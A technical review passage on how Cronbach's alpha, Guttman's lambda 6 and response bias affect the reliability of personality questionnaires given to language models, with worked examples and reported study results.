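Alpha cannot show whether a test measures one trait or several, because it depends on the mean of the covariances and not on how they are arranged. Cortina compares two sets of four items. In one, all the correlations are 0.3. In the other, two pairs of items correlate at 0.7 and the remaining four pairs at 0.1, which suggests two separate traits. The mean correlation is 0.3 in both sets, so both have a standardized alpha of 0.63. Sijtsma (2008), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness of Cronbach's Alpha*, concludes that alpha is unrelated to a test's internal structure and objects to its widespread use as evidence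 that a test measures one thing.

Psychologists call alpha a coefficient of internal consistency, which probably encourages this habit. Cortina separates internal consistency, meaning that the items are related to one another, from homogeneity, meaning that they all measure a single attribute. Internal consistency is necessary for homogeneity but not sufficient. Sühr and colleagues observed this difference in language models' answers, which had acceptable alphas even though a factor model with one factor per trait fitted them badly.

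A very high alpha may be a warning sign. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical questionnaires, advises suspicion of values above 0.90, because test writers can raise alpha by asking nearly the same question several times. If a test has 60 varied items, its length is often the more likely explanation for a high alpha.

### The 0.70 convention

Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.70 as the minimum for a usable scale and usually attribute the figure to Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. Its 1978 edition recommended 0.70 for the early stages of research, but at least 0.90 where important decisions about individuals depend on the score. Researchers have mostly ignored this distinction and used 0.70 as a general rule.

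An alpha of 0.70 means that 30% of the variance in scores is error, if alpha equals reliability. No calculation establishes 0.70 as the right cutoff, and whether that much error is tolerable depends on the purpose of the test. Cortina complains that authors typically report an alpha above 0.70 without interpreting it, and points out that a college admission test may be reliable enough to distinguish a score of 750 from 450 but not 750 from 749.

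The same cutoff is also far easier to reach with a long scale. By the standardized formula, an alpha of 0.70 requires a mean inter-item correlation of about 0.19 with ten items but less than 0.04 with 60.

Serapio-García and colleagues called coefficients below 0.50 unacceptable, those from 0.70 to 0.80 acceptable, and those of 0.90 or more excellent. To count as reliable, a scale had to reach 0.70 on alpha, Guttman's lambda 6 and McDonald's omega. Requiring all three guards against some of alpha's weaknesses, although the length of a 60-item scale still considerably raises its coefficients.

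### How alpha can be negative

Alpha can be negative, even though reliability is a share of variance and therefore cannot be. Alpha is negative when the variance of the total score is smaller than the sum of the item variances, which means that the average covariance between items is negative.

Often the cause is a scoring mistake. Suppose two of the four items that correlate at 0.5 are reverse-keyed and the tester forgets to flip them. The correlations within each pair are still 0.5, but the four correlations across the pairs become −0.5. The variance of the total falls from 10 to 2, and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/2) = −1.33. (Unlike a correlation, alpha can fall below −1.)

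A language model can produce the same pattern even when the scoring is correct. If some prompts make it agree more with every item, including "Make friends easily" and "Keep in the background", the flipped scores fall as the others rise. Researchers should therefore check the keying and test for response bias before concluding from a negative alpha that the respondent is incoherent.

On a long scale, alpha can be negative even when the items barely contradict each other. With 60 items of equal variance, a mean correlation of about −0.006 is enough for an alpha of −0.63. Alpha does not distinguish between strong positive and negative correlations that cancel out and items that are hardly correlated.

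### What Serapio-García and colleagues found

The table gives the lowest and highest alpha among the five IPIP-NEO scales for 12 of the 18 models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested. The number in a model's name is its parameter count in billions. Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, an early Google model.

| Model | Training | Lowest alpha | Highest alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 0.03 | 0.05 |
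| Llama 2 13B | Base | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | −0.63 | 0.07 |
| PaLM 62B | Base | −0.55 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 | 0.98 |
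| GPT-4o mini | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Instruction tuning made by far the biggest difference. The alphas of the base Llama 2 models were all near zero, apart from the −0.63 for openness in the 70B model. Knowing such a model's rating of one item under a given profile would therefore barely help predict its other ratings. PaLM 62B was more erratic, as the same answers gave negative alphas but values above 0.90 for the other two coefficients.

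The most likely reason is that base models are bad at the task because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. If a model largely ignores the biography, little else makes its answers vary together. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suggest that whatever helps a model follow instructions and understand language also helps it imitate a personality.

Size mattered less, and only among the instruction-tuned models. In the Flan-PaLM family, the lowest alpha rose from 0.75 to 0.84 to 0.95 as the models grew. Mistral 7B Instruct, which is not in the table, had alphas of at most 0.53, while those of the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct were mostly above 0.90. Serapio-García and colleagues report that reliability increased with size, but the Llama 2-Chat figures only partly support this. The 70B model did no better than the 13B model on any of the five scales, and was noticeably worse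 on openness (0.81 against 0.87).

The high alphas show that a model's answers to a scale's items tend to move together in the keyed direction when the persona changes. If a biography makes GPT-4o agree more with items about enjoying company, it also tends to make the model agree less with items about avoiding company. This is an achievement in playing characters, since a model that answered at random or agreed with every item would not get high alphas.

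The answers are less strongly correlated than a reader might expect from an alpha of 0.97. If the items have similar variances, Flan-PaLM 540B's alphas of 0.95 to 0.98 correspond to mean correlations between items of about 0.24 to 0.45, and GPT-4o's alphas correspond to about 0.24 to 0.35. Flan-PaLM 8B's "acceptable" alpha of 0.75 on openness requires a mean correlation of only 0.05.

Openness had the lowest alpha, or tied for it, in every instruction-tuned model in the table. This may be due more to the scale than to the models, because the IPIP-NEO's openness items range from imagination and artistic interests to political liberalism, and broad scales generally have lower alphas than narrow ones. For example, a biography about photography might well imply an interest in art but nothing about politics.

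Differences in test length also make it hard to compare studies. Sühr and colleagues found considerably lower alphas on the BFI-2 than those of the PaLM models on the IPIP-NEO, and suggested that the number of items might be one reason. A calculation for GPT-4 supports this. Its average alpha of 0.90 with fresh prompts came from only 12 items per trait, which implies a mean correlation between items of about 0.43. Sixty items that correlated equally well would have an alpha of 0.98, as high as the best result in the table.

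## Guttman's lambda 6: how well each item can be predicted from the others

Guttman's lambda 6 is a reliability coefficient based on how well the other items on a scale predict each item. Studies of language models tend to report it alongside alpha, and the two usually differ by only a few hundredths. But for the base model PaLM 62B, they differed by 1.48 on one scale.

### The procedure

The calculation has four steps:

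1. Take one item and find the weighted sum of the other items that comes closest to its scores across all respondents. (This is a multiple regression.)
2. Subtract the predicted scores from the actual ones and compute the variance of what is left.
3. Do the same for every item, and add up these unexplained variances.
4. Divide the sum by the variance of the total score, and subtract the result from 1.

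lambda 6 = 1 − sum of the unexplained item variances / variance of the total score

In the earlier example, four people rated one item 2, 2, 4 and 4 and another 1, 3, 3 and 5. Predicting the second item from the first gives 2, 2, 4 and 4. Each prediction is off by 1, so the unexplained variance is 1. Predicting the first item from the second gives 2, 3, 3 and 4. These are off by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the unexplained variance is 0.5. The total score has a variance of 5, so lambda 6 is 1 − (1 + 0.5)/5 = 0.70, compared with an alpha of 0.80 for the same ratings.

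If the items' errors are uncorrelated, lambda 6 cannot exceed the reliability. An accidentally high rating on one item is then unrelated to the ratings on the others, so a regression on those ratings cannot predict it. The unexplained variance therefore includes all of the item's error, plus any true variance that the other items fail to capture. When the errors are correlated, the regressions predict some of the error, and lambda 6, like alpha, can overestimate the reliability.

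### Six lower bounds and two small scales

Louis Guttman derived six lower bounds on reliability in 1945, and Cronbach later gave lambda 3 the name alpha. The table shows all six for two invented four-item scales in which every item has a variance of 1. The formulas come from *Numerical Differences Between Guttman’s Reliability Coefficients and the GLB* (Oosterwijk, van der Ark and Sijtsma, 2016).

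| Bound | What it relies on | All correlations 0.5 | Two unrelated pairs, 0.9 within each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda 1 | Treats all item variance as error | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Lambda 2 | The squared covariances | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Lambda 3 (alpha) | The average covariance | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Lambda 4 | The best split of the test into two parts | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Lambda 5 | The item with the largest covariances | 0.77 | 0.71 |
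| Lambda 6 | The regressions | 0.75 | 0.90 |

When every pair of items correlates at 0.5, the best prediction of an item gives each of the other three a weight of 0.25 and explains 37.5% of its variance. The unexplained variances add up to 4 × 0.625 = 2.5. The total score has a variance of 10, so lambda 6 is 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75, slightly below alpha.

The scale made of pairs might have two items about talkativeness and two about tidiness. Each item's partner explains 0.9² = 81% of its variance, and the other pair adds nothing. The unexplained variances add up to 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 and the total score's variance is 7.6, so lambda 6 is 1 − 0.76/7.6 = 0.90.

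Lambda 6, at 0.90, estimates the repeatability of the total score much better than alpha does, at 0.63. The reliability is 0.95 if the two items in each pair measure the same thing equally well. But lambda 6 is higher for this scale, whose total mixes two unrelated traits, than for the one whose items all correlate with each other. Lambda 6 rises when each item can be predicted from the others, and one near-duplicate per item is enough for that.

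William Revelle warns that lambda 6 is sensitive to "lumpyness", meaning clusters of closely related items, and is not evidence that a scale measures one thing. His warning appears in R Documentation's *alpha {psych}*, the manual page for a function that prints alpha and lambda 6 together. In calculations with up to eight items, Oosterwijk and colleagues found that stronger correlations within clusters raised lambda 6 more than they raised most of the other bounds.

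### PaLM 62B: a negative alpha and a lambda 6 of 0.93

In the work on language models, the coefficients differ most clearly on PaLM 62B's conscientiousness scale. For the same answers, Serapio-García and colleagues report an alpha of −0.55, a lambda 6 of 0.93 and an omega (computed from a factor model) of 1.00. By their labels, the alpha is "unacceptable" and the other two are "excellent".

On this 60-item scale, an alpha of −0.55 means that the variance of the total score is about 0.65 times the sum of the item variances. A lambda 6 of 0.93 means that the item variance the other items don't predict adds up to 0.07 of the total score's variance, which is about 0.05 (0.07 × 0.65) of the sum of the item variances. The other items therefore predict about 95% of the variance in a typical item.

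The model's other four scales give much the same result:

| PaLM 62B scale | Alpha | Lambda 6 | Variance of the total / sum of item variances | Item variance predicted by the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.93 | 97% |
| Extraversion | 0.57 | 0.98 | 2.28 | 95% |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 96% |
| Openness | −0.35 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.55 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 95% |

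The last two columns are approximate, because the published coefficients have only two decimals and the calculation assumes that the items have similar variances. Still, alpha varies widely across the five scales, while the predictable share hardly changes. The same calculation for GPT-4o's openness scale (alpha of 0.95, lambda 6 of 0.97) gives a predictable share of a little over half. PaLM 62B's answers were thus considerably more predictable from one another than GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o played its personas far better.

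So the answers followed some strong regularity that had little to do with whether agreeing with an item indicates more or less of the trait. Serapio-García and colleagues do not explain what it was, but it could plausibly have come from the prompts. If PaLM 62B's answers had depended only on the 25 wordings of lead-in and answer format, and not on the biographies, its 1,250 rows would have contained at most 25 different patterns of answers. A regression with 59 predictors can reproduce any 25 patterns exactly.

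The distribution of PaLM 62B's BFI scores also fits this explanation. For each trait, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were identical, so at least half of the profiles had the same or nearly the same score. The differences between the biographies had little effect on the scores.

Negative correlations between items lower alpha, but a regression uses them just as well as positive ones, so flipping a reverse-keyed item leaves its unexplained variance unchanged. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) lists 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items for the IPIP-NEO's neuroticism scale. Suppose the wording pushes all the ratings on a scale with this split up or down together, so that every pair of items correlates at 0.95 before flipping. After flipping, alpha is −0.62 and lambda 6 is 0.92.

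These invented figures are close to the real ones for conscientiousness, but that only shows that prompt wording could produce such a result. The explanation is still an inference, and the real pattern was probably messier, since two of the five alphas were above 0.50. Serapio-García and colleagues published the models' answers, so somebody could test the explanation by calculating how much of PaLM 62B's variance is between wordings and how much is between biographies.

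Lambda 6 sometimes shows a problem with the direction of the answers. In the earlier example, where four items correlate at 0.5 and the tester forgets to flip two of them, the variance of the total falls to 2 while the unexplained variances still add up to 2.5. Lambda 6 is then −0.25, which is plainly wrong for a reliability. But on a long scale, the unexplained variances can be so small that lambda 6 stays high even when the total has lost much of its variance.

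### Too few respondents

Regressions also fit chance patterns in the data, and the fit gets closer with more predictors. To predict one item of a 60-item scale, a regression estimates 60 numbers: a weight for each of the other 59 items and a constant. With 60 respondents or fewer, it can generally reproduce every score exactly, even if the scores are random. The unexplained variances are then zero and lambda 6 is 1.

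Software may conceal this. Programs usually obtain the predictable share of each item by inverting the correlation matrix, which is impossible when there are no more respondents than items. According to R Documentation's *smc {psych}*, the function that supplies these shares used to return 1 for every item in this case, which makes lambda 6 exactly 1. Newer versions use a pseudo-inverse, which exists for any matrix, but the result may be meaningless. For two identical items, which predict each other perfectly, it gives a predictable share of −3 instead of 1.

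This rules out lambda 6 for most studies in which the respondents are different models. Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models, fewer than the 60 items on each trait scale. They measured internal consistency by the mean correlation between items, which requires no regression. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports alpha and split-half reliability, both above 0.92 for every factor. Even omega could not be estimated for two of its five factors, because they had too many items for the estimation procedure. The paper also recomputes the coefficients on runs that were not used to choose the items, and they hardly change. This is a sensible check on the choice of items, but the runs come from the same 25 models.

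Lambda 6 needs many more respondents than items to be accurate. If 60 items are unrelated, the regressions will explain about 59/(n − 1) of each item's variance by chance, where n is the number of respondents. Lambda 6 will therefore be roughly 0.60 with 100 respondents, 0.24 with 250 and 0.05 with 1,250, even though the true reliability is zero.

Oosterwijk, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2017), in *Overestimation of Reliability by Guttman’s λ4, λ5, and λ6*, measured the problem on shorter tests by simulating 5,000 datasets for each combination of test length, sample size and correlation between two underlying traits. With 15 items and 50 respondents, lambda 6 was higher than the true reliability in 76% to 85% of the datasets. This fell to 7% to 19% with 250 respondents, and to at most 4% with 500. They suggest reporting lambda 2 instead, because it involves no such fitting, and mention alpha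 as another possibility. If only the ratio of respondents to items matters, 50 respondents for 15 items would correspond to 200 for a 60-item scale.

The 1,250 rows in the persona design of Serapio-García and colleagues come from only 50 biographies, which is fewer than the 60 items on a scale. If prompt wording had no effect on a model, its data would contain at most 50 different rows, and lambda 6 would be 1 regardless of how coherently the model played its characters. Real models do react to wording, so the regressions have more than 50 distinct rows to fit, but lambda 6 values of 0.97 to 0.99 for models such as GPT-4o are probably still somewhat inflated. Repeating the analysis with several hundred biographies could show by how much.

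### Reporting it beside alpha

Lambda 6 is most useful when compared with alpha. According to Revelle's manual page, alpha is higher when all the items reflect the trait equally strongly, and lambda 6 is higher when the items form clusters or differ in how strongly they reflect it. Lambda 6 is normally slightly higher for the IPIP-NEO because each trait scale covers six narrower facets. For example, if each facet has ten items that correlate at 0.4 with each other and at 0.1 with the rest, alpha is 0.91 and lambda 6 is 0.93. If the gap is as large as PaLM 62B's, the researcher should check whether the correlations follow the traits, the keying of the items or the wording of the prompts.

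Alpha and Guttman's lambda can both be high because of how a model was prompted. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x22B and Claude 3 Haiku to act as someone high or low in a trait, then gave them the BFI items for that trait. Both coefficients exceeded 0.85, and they concluded that the answers "may be considered real and plausible". But a prompt that names the trait and the desired level could by itself lead a model to answer all the items alike. They also found that none of the four models simulated personality consistently across the traits, so the high coefficients didn't even show that the models had followed the instruction well.

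Serapio-García and colleagues considered a high value on any single coefficient insufficient, so they required alpha, lambda 6 and omega all to reach 0.70. They note that the number of items affects both alpha and lambda 6, and they included omega to measure whether the items reflect one underlying factor. Requiring all three makes sense if they fail in different circumstances, but they are all calculated from the same answers, so a shared influence such as prompt wording can raise them together.

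Across the 40 trait scales of the eight PaLM and GPT models, only alpha indicated any reliability problems. It was below 0.70 on five scales, all of them PaLM 62B's, while lambda 6 was never below 0.92 and omega never below 0.89. Lambda 6 was 0.99 for both PaLM 62B's and GPT-4o's agreeableness scores, so the two models' scores would have been rated equally reliable on that measure alone.

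## Response bias: how answering in one direction can raise alpha

A response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one option, regardless of the item's content. If some respondents generally give high ratings and others generally give low ones, their ratings of any two items will correlate, even if the items are unrelated in content. On a scale without reverse-keyed items, this alone can produce a high alpha.

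Reverse-keyed items can expose response bias, because a trait moves the ratings of forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while a bias moves them all the same way. Meyer and colleagues built a measurement model on this idea and applied it to 56 language models. They conclude that the psychological profiles researchers have reported for language models are largely artifacts of the questionnaires.

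### Trait, bias and noise

In the measurement model, each rating is a sum:

forward-keyed item: rating = midpoint + trait + bias + noise

reverse-keyed item: rating = midpoint − trait + bias + noise

The midpoint of a five-point scale is 3. The trait is how far the respondent is above or below that midpoint on, for example, neuroticism. The bias is the respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and the noise varies from item to item.

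Suppose one respondent is a point above the midpoint in neuroticism and has no bias. Apart from noise, this respondent gives a 4 to "I worry about things" and a 2 to "I keep my cool". Another respondent is at the midpoint in neuroticism but has a bias of 1, and gives a 4 to both. The two would get the same score on a questionnaire that asked only about worrying.

### Ten items and no trait

A hypothetical example shows how much the keying matters. The respondents to a ten-item scale do not differ in the trait. Their response biases have a variance of 1, and so does the noise in each item. Each item then has a variance of 2, so the ten item variances add up to 20.

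If all ten items are forward-keyed, each respondent's bias enters the total score ten times, so bias contributes 10² × 1 = 100 to the total's variance and noise contributes another 10. Alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 20/110) = 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent.

If the same respondents answer in the same way but five of the items are reverse-keyed, the bias enters the total five times with a plus sign and, after flipping, five times with a minus sign. It cancels out, leaving only the noise. The variance of the total is then 10, and alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 20/10) = −1.11.

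| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Variance of the total score | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 74 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 46 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 14 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 10 | −1.11 |

One reverse-keyed item is not enough, since alpha would still pass the usual cutoff of 0.70. If the respondents differed in the trait instead, with a variance of 1 and no bias, alpha would be 0.91 in every row.

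Real respondents' answers probably reflect both the trait and a response bias. If trait, bias and noise each have a variance of 1, a scale of ten forward-keyed items has an alpha of 0.95, but the trait accounts for only 48% of the variance in total scores. Reversing five of the items raises the trait's share to 91% and lowers alpha to 0.81, so the scale with the lower alpha measures the trait much better.

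### Reverse keying as a diagnostic

The same model gives a simple test of whether trait or bias dominates. For each respondent, the researcher averages the raw ratings separately for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. With enough items, the noise mostly averages out, so the forward average is approximately midpoint + trait + bias and the reverse average is approximately midpoint − trait + bias.

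The researcher then correlates the two averages across respondents. Differences in bias push the averages up or down together, and differences in the trait push them apart. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Each average has a variance equal to the sum of the two, so:

correlation = (bias variance − trait variance) / (bias variance + trait variance)

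Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 2 gives the share of this variance that comes from bias:

bias share = bias variance / (bias variance + trait variance) = (1 + correlation) / 2

A correlation of −0.8 means a bias share of 10%, zero means 50% (trait and bias vary equally), and +0.8 means 90%. Noise left in the averages pulls the correlation toward zero, so trait-dominated and bias-dominated groups look more alike than they are.

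The two averages also give estimates of a single respondent's trait and bias. Half their difference estimates the trait relative to the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. A model that averages 4.1 on the forward items and 3.5 on the reverse items has an estimated trait level 0.3 above the midpoint and an estimated bias of 0.8.

Sühr and colleagues used nearly the same measure in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without personas and calculated an "agree bias", the average score on the forward-keyed items minus the average flipped score on the reverse-keyed ones. On a five-point scale, this is exactly twice the bias in the formula above. The agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. Among more than a million people, the average was close to zero, but about one person in nine had a higher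 bias than GPT-4.

Three models could show that the bias existed, but not whether it explained the differences between models. That requires a panel.

### Fifty-six models without personas

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary models. The proprietary group included three Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.4, and models from Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO once, at temperature zero, with every item in a fresh prompt. The researchers told each model to act as a respondent but gave it no persona. For comparison, they used an existing dataset of 20,993 people.

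This inventory suits the test because 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The table gives the correlations between the forward and reverse averages.

| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

People who agreed that they worry tended to disagree that they keep their cool, whereas models that agreed with one kind of item tended to agree with the other too. The bias share was 81% to 90% for the models and 9% to 16% for people.

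Five of the models gave the same number in answer to every item, which is pure response bias. They did not create the result on their own, because the correlations without them were still between +0.55 and +0.74, equivalent to bias shares of about 78% to 87%. Language models often mishandle words like "not", but this does not explain the result either, because leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain such words changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

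A bias share describes differences between respondents, so it can be high because the bias varies a lot or because the trait varies little. If every developer had trained its models to be equally agreeable, the trait would hardly vary and even small differences in bias would dominate. However, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which fits models with no strong leanings better than models that share a strong one.

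A larger panel also suggests that models differ little on the Big Five. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The results of Meyer and colleagues would predict such small differences if the inventory was roughly balanced, because balanced keying removes most of the bias from a score.

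### Larger and proprietary models

Larger models also show the bias. Among the 46 open-weight models, it declined only slightly as size increased, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25 that were not statistically significant for any trait.

The proprietary models showed less bias. Their typical bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. The forward and reverse averages still correlated positively across these ten models, but less strongly than across the open-weight ones. Meyer and colleagues treat this correlation as descriptive only, because ten models are too few for the usual statistical tests.

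They also compare the models with the average person, whose bias is smaller than that of either group. This comparison is harsh on the models because averaging thousands of people removes noise, as the researchers intended, but also cancels the biases of people who lean high against those of people who lean low. A single model's bias is not cancelled in this way, so the median individual is a fairer standard. By that standard, the best current models are not far from human levels of bias on a personality questionnaire.

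Across all the models, the average size of the response bias was larger on the risk-taking instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain more about personality tests, including how people typically answer them.

### Twenty-nine instruments

The 24 instruments on risk come from a set that 1,507 people had already completed. Most are self-report scales, and a few are tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Keying also applies to a lottery task. If the riskier lottery is option B in some problems and option A in others, a respondent who likes risk has to switch letters, while one who simply prefers the letter B picks it every time.

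Together with the five personality scales, this made 29 instruments, whose share of reverse-keyed items ranged from none to half (balanced). Across the instruments, this share correlated at −0.95 with the mean correlation between items in the models' answers. Where few or no items were reversed, the mean correlation was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On the balanced instruments, the mean correlation was close to zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −0.52.

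In people, the correlation between keying and consistency was only −0.41. People answered less consistently than the models on the forward-keyed scales and more consistently on the balanced ones. A model's high alpha on a forward-keyed scale is therefore weak evidence of a trait, even when it is higher than the alpha of a human sample.

The correlation of −0.95 was calculated across existing instruments, which differ in more than their keying. The 29 instruments also come from only 13 questionnaires and tasks, so they are not fully independent, and the published confidence interval of −0.98 to −0.90 is probably too narrow. But the pattern was much weaker when people answered the same instruments, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to be the main cause. The positive correlations within the IPIP-NEO separately support this conclusion.

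Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions. They varied whether the model could see the earlier items, whether they read its answer from generated text or from probabilities, and the order of the response options. In some conditions they gave the model a real participant's earlier answers as if they were its own. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Splitting the panel at the median size of 7.5 billion parameters made almost no difference in any condition.

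Reversing the response options for every item did not help, because a preference for one end of the scale still affects all the items alike. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the options for only half the items. A model that prefers the number 5 would then agree with one half and disagree with the other, so the preference would largely cancel out. This would take much less work than writing new reverse-keyed items, but they have not tested it.

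The bias also makes a model's profile depend on which items the researcher picks. A model that is exactly average in neuroticism and has a bias of 0.5 scores 3.5 on forward-keyed items alone and 2.5, after flipping, on reverse-keyed items alone. One researcher could therefore describe the model as rather anxious and another as rather calm. Meyer and colleagues found substantial gaps of this kind even in Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

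### What causes the bias

Meyer and colleagues do not know what causes the response bias. Acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, fits poorly because some models in the larger panel leaned toward high ratings and others toward low ones. Sühr and colleagues had suspected something similar to acquiescence in 2023, when they suggested that human raters had rewarded the models for agreeing during training. Social desirability fits no better, since a model that answered to look good would accept flattering items and reject unflattering ones, and this measurement model counts that pattern as trait. The bias is not random either, because its size and direction were stable within each model, especially within one questionnaire.

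Another study found models leaning away from agreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, worded in several ways. In the neutral version, the models had to say whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". In other versions, they answered yes or no to "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?". In English, all five models rejected the proposed answer more often in the yes/no version than in the neutral one. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

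Braun interprets the English results as a bias toward the word "no", regardless of what it means. The published counts do not support this very well. In the neutral version, GPT-4o chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,129 times out of 3,394. A consistent model would answer "no" to the "disagree" question equally often, and a bias toward "no" should raise that number. GPT-4o answered "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also fell short of their neutral counts. The models seem either to have shifted away from the proposed answer under both wordings or to have mishandled the double negative, and neither is human-style acquiescence.

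A bias may also have several components that partly cancel out. In a yes/no question, the word "yes", its position among the options and affirming the question normally occur together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them separately in 1.35 million trials with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models had to say whether they approved of, or opposed, courses of action in moral dilemmas.

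Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had an overall bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of this bias (−0.70) was against the word "yes", and the rest (−0.21) favored whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased in the yes/no format (−0.08), but it favored the affirming answer by 0.42 when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B. A test that only reverses the questions would have missed this bias, so a low bias in one response format does not guarantee a low bias in another. More reasoning reduced Luna's bias in the letter format to 0.22.

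These figures should not be applied directly to personality questionnaires, because when the same models rated the courses of action on numerical scales, their answers depended much less on how the question was phrased.

Huang's results also suggest that bias matters most when a model is close to indifferent between courses of action. The question's format often decided the answer in those cases, whereas models that clearly favoured one course answered consistently across formats. A default model may well be close to indifferent about whether it likes parties, so the format could largely determine its rating. That would explain why bias dominates the differences between default models, though nobody has yet shown that this is the reason.

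### Why personas can still give high alphas

In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, GPT-4o's alphas on the same inventory were between 0.95 and 0.97 when it was given personas. Response bias alone could not have produced these values, because it almost cancels out of the total score on a nearly balanced scale.

The two studies are compatible because one used personas as respondents and the other used default models. A persona gives the model a basis for agreeing with some items and rejecting others, which adds trait variance that the default models seem to lack.

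The neuroticism scale, with its 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose bias and noise each have a variance of 1. Among default models with no trait variance, the total score has a variance of (33 − 27)² + 60 = 96, the item variances add up to 120, and alpha is −0.25. If personas add a trait variance of 1 while the items, bias and noise stay the same, the variance of the total rises by 60² to 3,696, the item variances add up to 180, and alpha is 0.97.

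In the persona case of this example, the bias varies as much as the trait, so the forward and reverse averages would be uncorrelated and the bias share would be 50%. An alpha of 0.97 on a balanced scale is therefore good evidence that the trait scores vary systematically across personas, but not that the model is free of bias. A researcher who gave the same personas only forward-keyed items could still get badly distorted scores.

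If the personas dominate a model's answers, its answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items should be clearly negatively correlated. Others could check this in Serapio-García and colleagues' data. Results from Sühr and colleagues suggest that personas do not always dominate. When three models answered the BFI-2 with personas, only GPT-4 answered forward- and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions to any noticeable degree.

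Which design is more relevant depends on the claim. Meyer and colleagues argue that a model's default state matters most because that is what people use, although they acknowledge that researchers have not settled what counts as an individual model. Their results are a serious problem for claims that one company's chatbot is more extraverted than another's. The results are much less relevant when a company gives its chatbot a detailed character, because that case is closer to a persona study.

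They also do not show that default models are all alike. In the word ratings that Kriegmair analysed, models' individual reactions to particular words, apart from any general tendency to rate high or low, accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance, compared with 32.1% for what the models agreed on. The model-specific share ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it suggests a gender. Those ratings used a temperature of 1 and five repetitions, so the differences are not limited to the temperature of zero that Meyer and colleagues used. It is not yet known whether they predict how the models behave in other tasks.

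## Whether the items share one factor: McDonald's omega and factor analysis

A scale can have a high alpha without measuring a single trait, even if reverse-keyed items keep response bias out of the score. To check whether it measures one trait, psychometricians use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying variables (factors) that could account for the correlations among many items. With a Big Five questionnaire, factor analysis can also show whether the five scales measure five different things, as they largely do in people. Researchers have mostly failed to find the same structure in language models' answers, although the result depends heavily on what they count as a respondent.

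### Loadings and residuals

In the simplest factor model, every item on a scale reflects one common factor:

item score = loading × factor + residual

The loading is how strongly the item reflects the factor, and the residual is everything else that affects the score, including random error. If the items and the factor all have a variance of 1, an item's loading is its correlation with the factor. The model assumes that the residuals are unrelated, so two items correlate only because they share the factor, and their correlation should equal the product of their loadings.

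For example, suppose two items have loadings of 0.9 and two others have loadings of 0.3. The model predicts a correlation of 0.81 between the two strong items, 0.09 between the two weak ones, and 0.27 between a strong item and a weak one. If the weak items actually correlate at 0.5, they must share something besides the factor. Perhaps one is nearly a rewording of the other.

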